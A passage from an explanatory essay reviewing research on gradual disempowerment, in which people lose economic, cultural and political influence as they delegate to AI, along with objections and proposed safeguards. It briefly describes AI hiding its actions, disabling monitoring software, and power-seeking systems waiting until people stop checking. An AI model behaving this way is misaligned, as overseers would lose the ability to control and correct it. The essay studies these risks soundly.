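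People might become richer while this happened. Suppose wages and income from capital each make up half of an economy's income, and wages grow by 2% a year while income from capital grows by 10%. After 20 years, workers would earn 49% more in total, but their share of income would have fallen from 50% to 18%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

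The part of this argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. If AIs wrote and read most published work, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so the character entered the training data of later models. Users could then get unrelated models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instructions. But Sydney did little harm and spread largely because people found it interesting, so the example falls short of a culture that has no use for people.

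Governments would adopt AI because rival governments did, and because it could work around the clock without taking bribes. Crime might fall and public services might improve. But machines would also replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse a ruler's orders today. AI might draft laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to explain them. People could keep voting, but their votes could have less and less effect on what the government did.

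Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to repair a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden onto that government. People who used to fund it would now live on its payments, and it could threaten to cut them off. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. In the town, the warehouse owners might sponsor the local newspaper and fund a councillor who promised to keep their taxes low.

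People who live on public money aren't always powerless, though. Many pensioners live on it, and politicians still work hard to please them because they vote. That protection would weaken only if a government could ignore an election, which is difficult while it needs officials and soldiers who might refuse to go along. So losing wages would probably matter less by itself than if the work of those officials and soldiers were automated too.

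### What the labour share can show

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, workers would probably be receiving a smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues put the American labour share at around 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. A fall well below that level would be only weak evidence for their argument.

Different measures of the labour share can't be compared directly, because some include part of what self-employed people earn, while others cover only employees and so are lower. Employees' share of American income had been falling slowly for decades before people used chatbots at work, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the market power of large companies as well as machines. Gross income also includes money that only replaces worn-out equipment, and AI companies have bought many chips that wear out quickly. The share could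 therefore fall even if AI had replaced no workers.

The evidence on how AI affects employment is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment. Other studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes the same pattern and notes that most of the evidence predates autonomous AI agents.

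The trouble among young workers affects more than their incomes. An employer who stops hiring junior lawyers saves money now, but in 15 years may have no senior lawyers who can check the AI. Total employment could look healthy for most of that time.

Rising wages wouldn't refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. This is plausible, since the remaining human workers become more valuable while machines still depend on them. But it makes the argument hard to test, because the theory predicts both rising and falling wages.

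We also can't tell from wages who is making the decisions. A warehouse owner who signs whatever the AI drafts may earn as much as one who reads every page. Sharma and colleagues think teams of people and AI will compete with unaided people before AI does so on its own. If the AI shapes a team's work more than its human members do, people could lose influence while keeping their jobs and salaries.

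Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring other things, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. Figures like these would be a much better test than the labour share, but harder to collect, partly because a company may not know how often its managers accept an AI's advice.

### Accumulating harms and declining autonomy

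The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh expects a gradual decline to end more suddenly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, which a superintelligent AI causes directly, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

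Suppose a serious shock comes once every ten years, and society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from each one. Over 50 years, or five shocks, the risk of collapse is about 5%. If accumulated damage raised that 1% chance to 20%, the risk over the same period would be 67%. The shocks might have nothing to do with AI. A pandemic that a country could have handled in 2015 might destroy it later, if by then nobody believed what doctors or officials told them.

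Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that keeps growing without people, but the general collapse Kasirzadeh describes would probably stop the AI systems too, since they would lose the workers who repair them. People might then lose control without any particular person or AI system gaining it.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a future in which AI acts in people's best interests and makes better choices than they would. Anyone who ignores it ends up with a worse job or a worse marriage, so people gradually stop deciding for themselves and lose the ability to do so. Krook compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for an adult who can't manage their own affairs.

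Krook assumes that no reward could make up for losing one's autonomy, and supports this with the case of slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy. The comparison is strained, because an enslaved person can't leave, while someone who takes good advice can stop taking it. It is more convincing if institutions refuse to accept human decisions, which Krook also expects. For example, an insurer might decline to cover a surgeon who overruled the AI, so the surgeon would have to either defer to it or give up surgery.

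### Passive and active loss of control

Researchers increasingly treat these accounts as one kind of *loss of control*, a term many people associate with an AI that escapes or resists being switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two forms. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or disabling the software that monitors them. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI so widely and heavily for decisions and other important functions that they lose control without the AI having to resist them.

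*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive form more fully, drawing on the previous year's edition of the safety report. In that account, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively.

According to the 2026 report, active loss of control requires an AI that is able to undermine control, has a tendency to do so, and has enough access to succeed. Passive loss of control doesn't require that tendency. It could happen even with a perfectly obedient AI, so a test for deception or a desire for power could find nothing wrong.

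The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active form. A separate chapter on human autonomy discusses some similar scenarios, alongside evidence about fading skills and emotional dependence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active and passive forms in its definition, which is AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues for focusing on what humans can no longer do rather than on what AIs can do. That seems the better test for passive cases, because a town where nobody remembers how to run the water supply has a problem regardless of what its AI is like.

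The two forms could overlap. A power-seeking AI would have an easier time in a society where people had stopped checking what AIs do, and it might do nothing suspicious until then. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave this way.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these accounts leave out how people would react. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, and thinks both describe a society that slides towards disaster with little serious opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas in a real society harm from a technology also produces strikes, laws and angry voters, which can slow it down.

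He gives several reasons to expect a less smooth path:

- **People respond to what they believe.** If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of AI could similarly change events well before AI justified it.
- **People organise.** English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. People worried about AI have already gone on hunger strike, tried to sabotage training data and, in the case of American screenwriters, walked out to demand rules on its use.
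- **Countries differ.** The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to adopt AI in the same way or at the same speed.
- **Early choices can last.** Britain settled a dispute between rival railway widths with a law in 1846, and decisions about AI made now could have similarly long effects.
- **People dislike losing their freedom.** Some may love their AI companions, but others may rebel against systems that tell them what to do.

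Jedlička imagines one political camp of people whose jobs or affections depend on AI and another of people who have lost out because of it. He uses *social singularity* to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reactions could then prevent it from coming true.

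This is a serious gap in the accounts he criticises, but he overstates it a little. They do discuss resistance, but predict that it will fail. Christiano writes that some states might "really put on the brakes", but that they would then fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's third version, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the public and the government.

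How easily countries could resist depends on how much economic growth they would give up. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and one limits its use of AI. If the limits reduce its growth from 4% a year to 3%, its economy will be 82% as large as the other's after 20 years, and voters might well accept that. If they reduce it from 10% to 3%, its economy will be only 27% as large, and it may struggle to defend itself. So Jedlička's argument is more convincing for modest AI than for AI that could replace nearly everyone.

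His examples also partly support the view of Kulveit and colleagues that resistance works best while institutions need people's work. The Luddites lost, and he admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief. American screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023, when studios still couldn't make their shows without them. Backlash is likely, but it would have to come before institutions stop needing people's work.

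Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would end well, since a failed revolt could strengthen the people in charge. He accepts that events might match the gradual accounts for a long time before any unrest. He also warns that past societies' escapes from technological traps don't guarantee that we will escape this one.

### Owners, taxes and honest advisers

Another objection, which the podcast host Wiblin put to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is that if people own all the AIs, the profits still go to people. They could hold shares in AI companies or tax them. Economists also disagree about how far wages would fall. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some predict only modest effects and expect new kinds of work to appear, while others think wages and employment could fall a long way if AI outperforms people at nearly everything.

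Ownership would protect people's incomes better than their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats didn't starve, though, so their history is a better precedent for losing relative influence than for extinction. Many people also own almost nothing that could produce an income, and they would have to rely on a government willing to share tax revenue with them.

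A third group of critics thinks that if things were going badly, well-aligned AI advisers would warn people in time, and people would change course. Someone who controls a company or a government would want honest advice about where it was heading, and voters could ask their own AIs whether politicians were misleading them.

Defenders of the argument reply that a warning wouldn't solve the problem. An honest AI might tell a citizen that the country was heading for disempowerment and needed to reform its whole system of government, but be unable to say how one citizen could bring that about. A company that slowed down on its AI's advice would still lose business if its rivals didn't slow down too. But good advisers would help more than these defenders suggest, because they could draft agreements between rivals and check that everyone was keeping to them. People who agreed about a danger have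 often been defeated by failures to reach such agreements or verify compliance.

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI that does what its developer wants could help the developer win a race that harms everyone, while an AI that cared about humanity's long-term interests might refuse. Critics who have the second kind in mind find gradual disempowerment less likely.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that all humans could lose power even if researchers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Krook would reject that suggestion outright. A more modest answer is that people should be able to take the decisions back if they turn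 out to be wrong about the AI.

Other guesses about the risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to human-level AI in a way that leads to extinction. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI development continued as usual and 5% with practical precautions, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. These are opinions, and there is no similar historical case from which to work out a better figure.

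### Whether people could still stop helping

An AI looking for its first helper needs one particular person to say yes. In gradual disempowerment, hundreds of millions of people help by doing their jobs and buying what they need, and no one person's help is essential. If the warehouse owner started reading every document again, little would change in the town. Counting helpers is therefore a poor way to judge this danger, which depends more on whether enough people could stop at the same time.

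The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of such decisions in 1978. Suppose 100 companies have handed hiring to AI and would all like to put people back in charge, but nearly all are unwilling to do it alone. One will switch whatever the others do, another will switch once one company has, another once two have, and so on. All 100 end up switching. Now suppose the company that needed one other to go first needs two instead. The first company still switches, but none of the other 99 follow.

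The two groups are almost identical, and a survey of their managers would probably miss the difference. The model supports Jedlička's view that sudden opposition could surprise everyone. It also shows how a society could stay stuck with something that nearly all its members would like to change.

Even if everyone agreed, they might depend on the AIs too much to stop. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees", with humans making up about 7% of the workforce. He said it would then be too late to reverse the change, because humans would have no other way of getting the work done, the AIs could stop them, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose the reversal.

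If Cotra's guess is right, AI systems still need tens of millions of people, so people could force a change if they agreed on one. That power shrinks as robots take over mines, power stations and chip factories. Meanwhile, people come to need AI more as they forget how to run hospitals and food deliveries without it.

People could become unable to stop relying on AI well before AI became self-sufficient. If a country's hospitals could no longer work without AI, the technicians who maintain the computers could still shut it down by going on strike, but they would have a very good reason not to, because patients might die within hours. Cotra's measure of self-sufficiency wouldn't detect this dependence, because it covers only what AIs could do without people.

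Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to help people keep control. Governments could require people to make certain critical decisions, tax income from AI to support human workers, and limit what AIs may own. They could also require AI systems to produce laws and reports that people can understand. The researchers call rules that restrict AI's influence stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round rules that cost them more money, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
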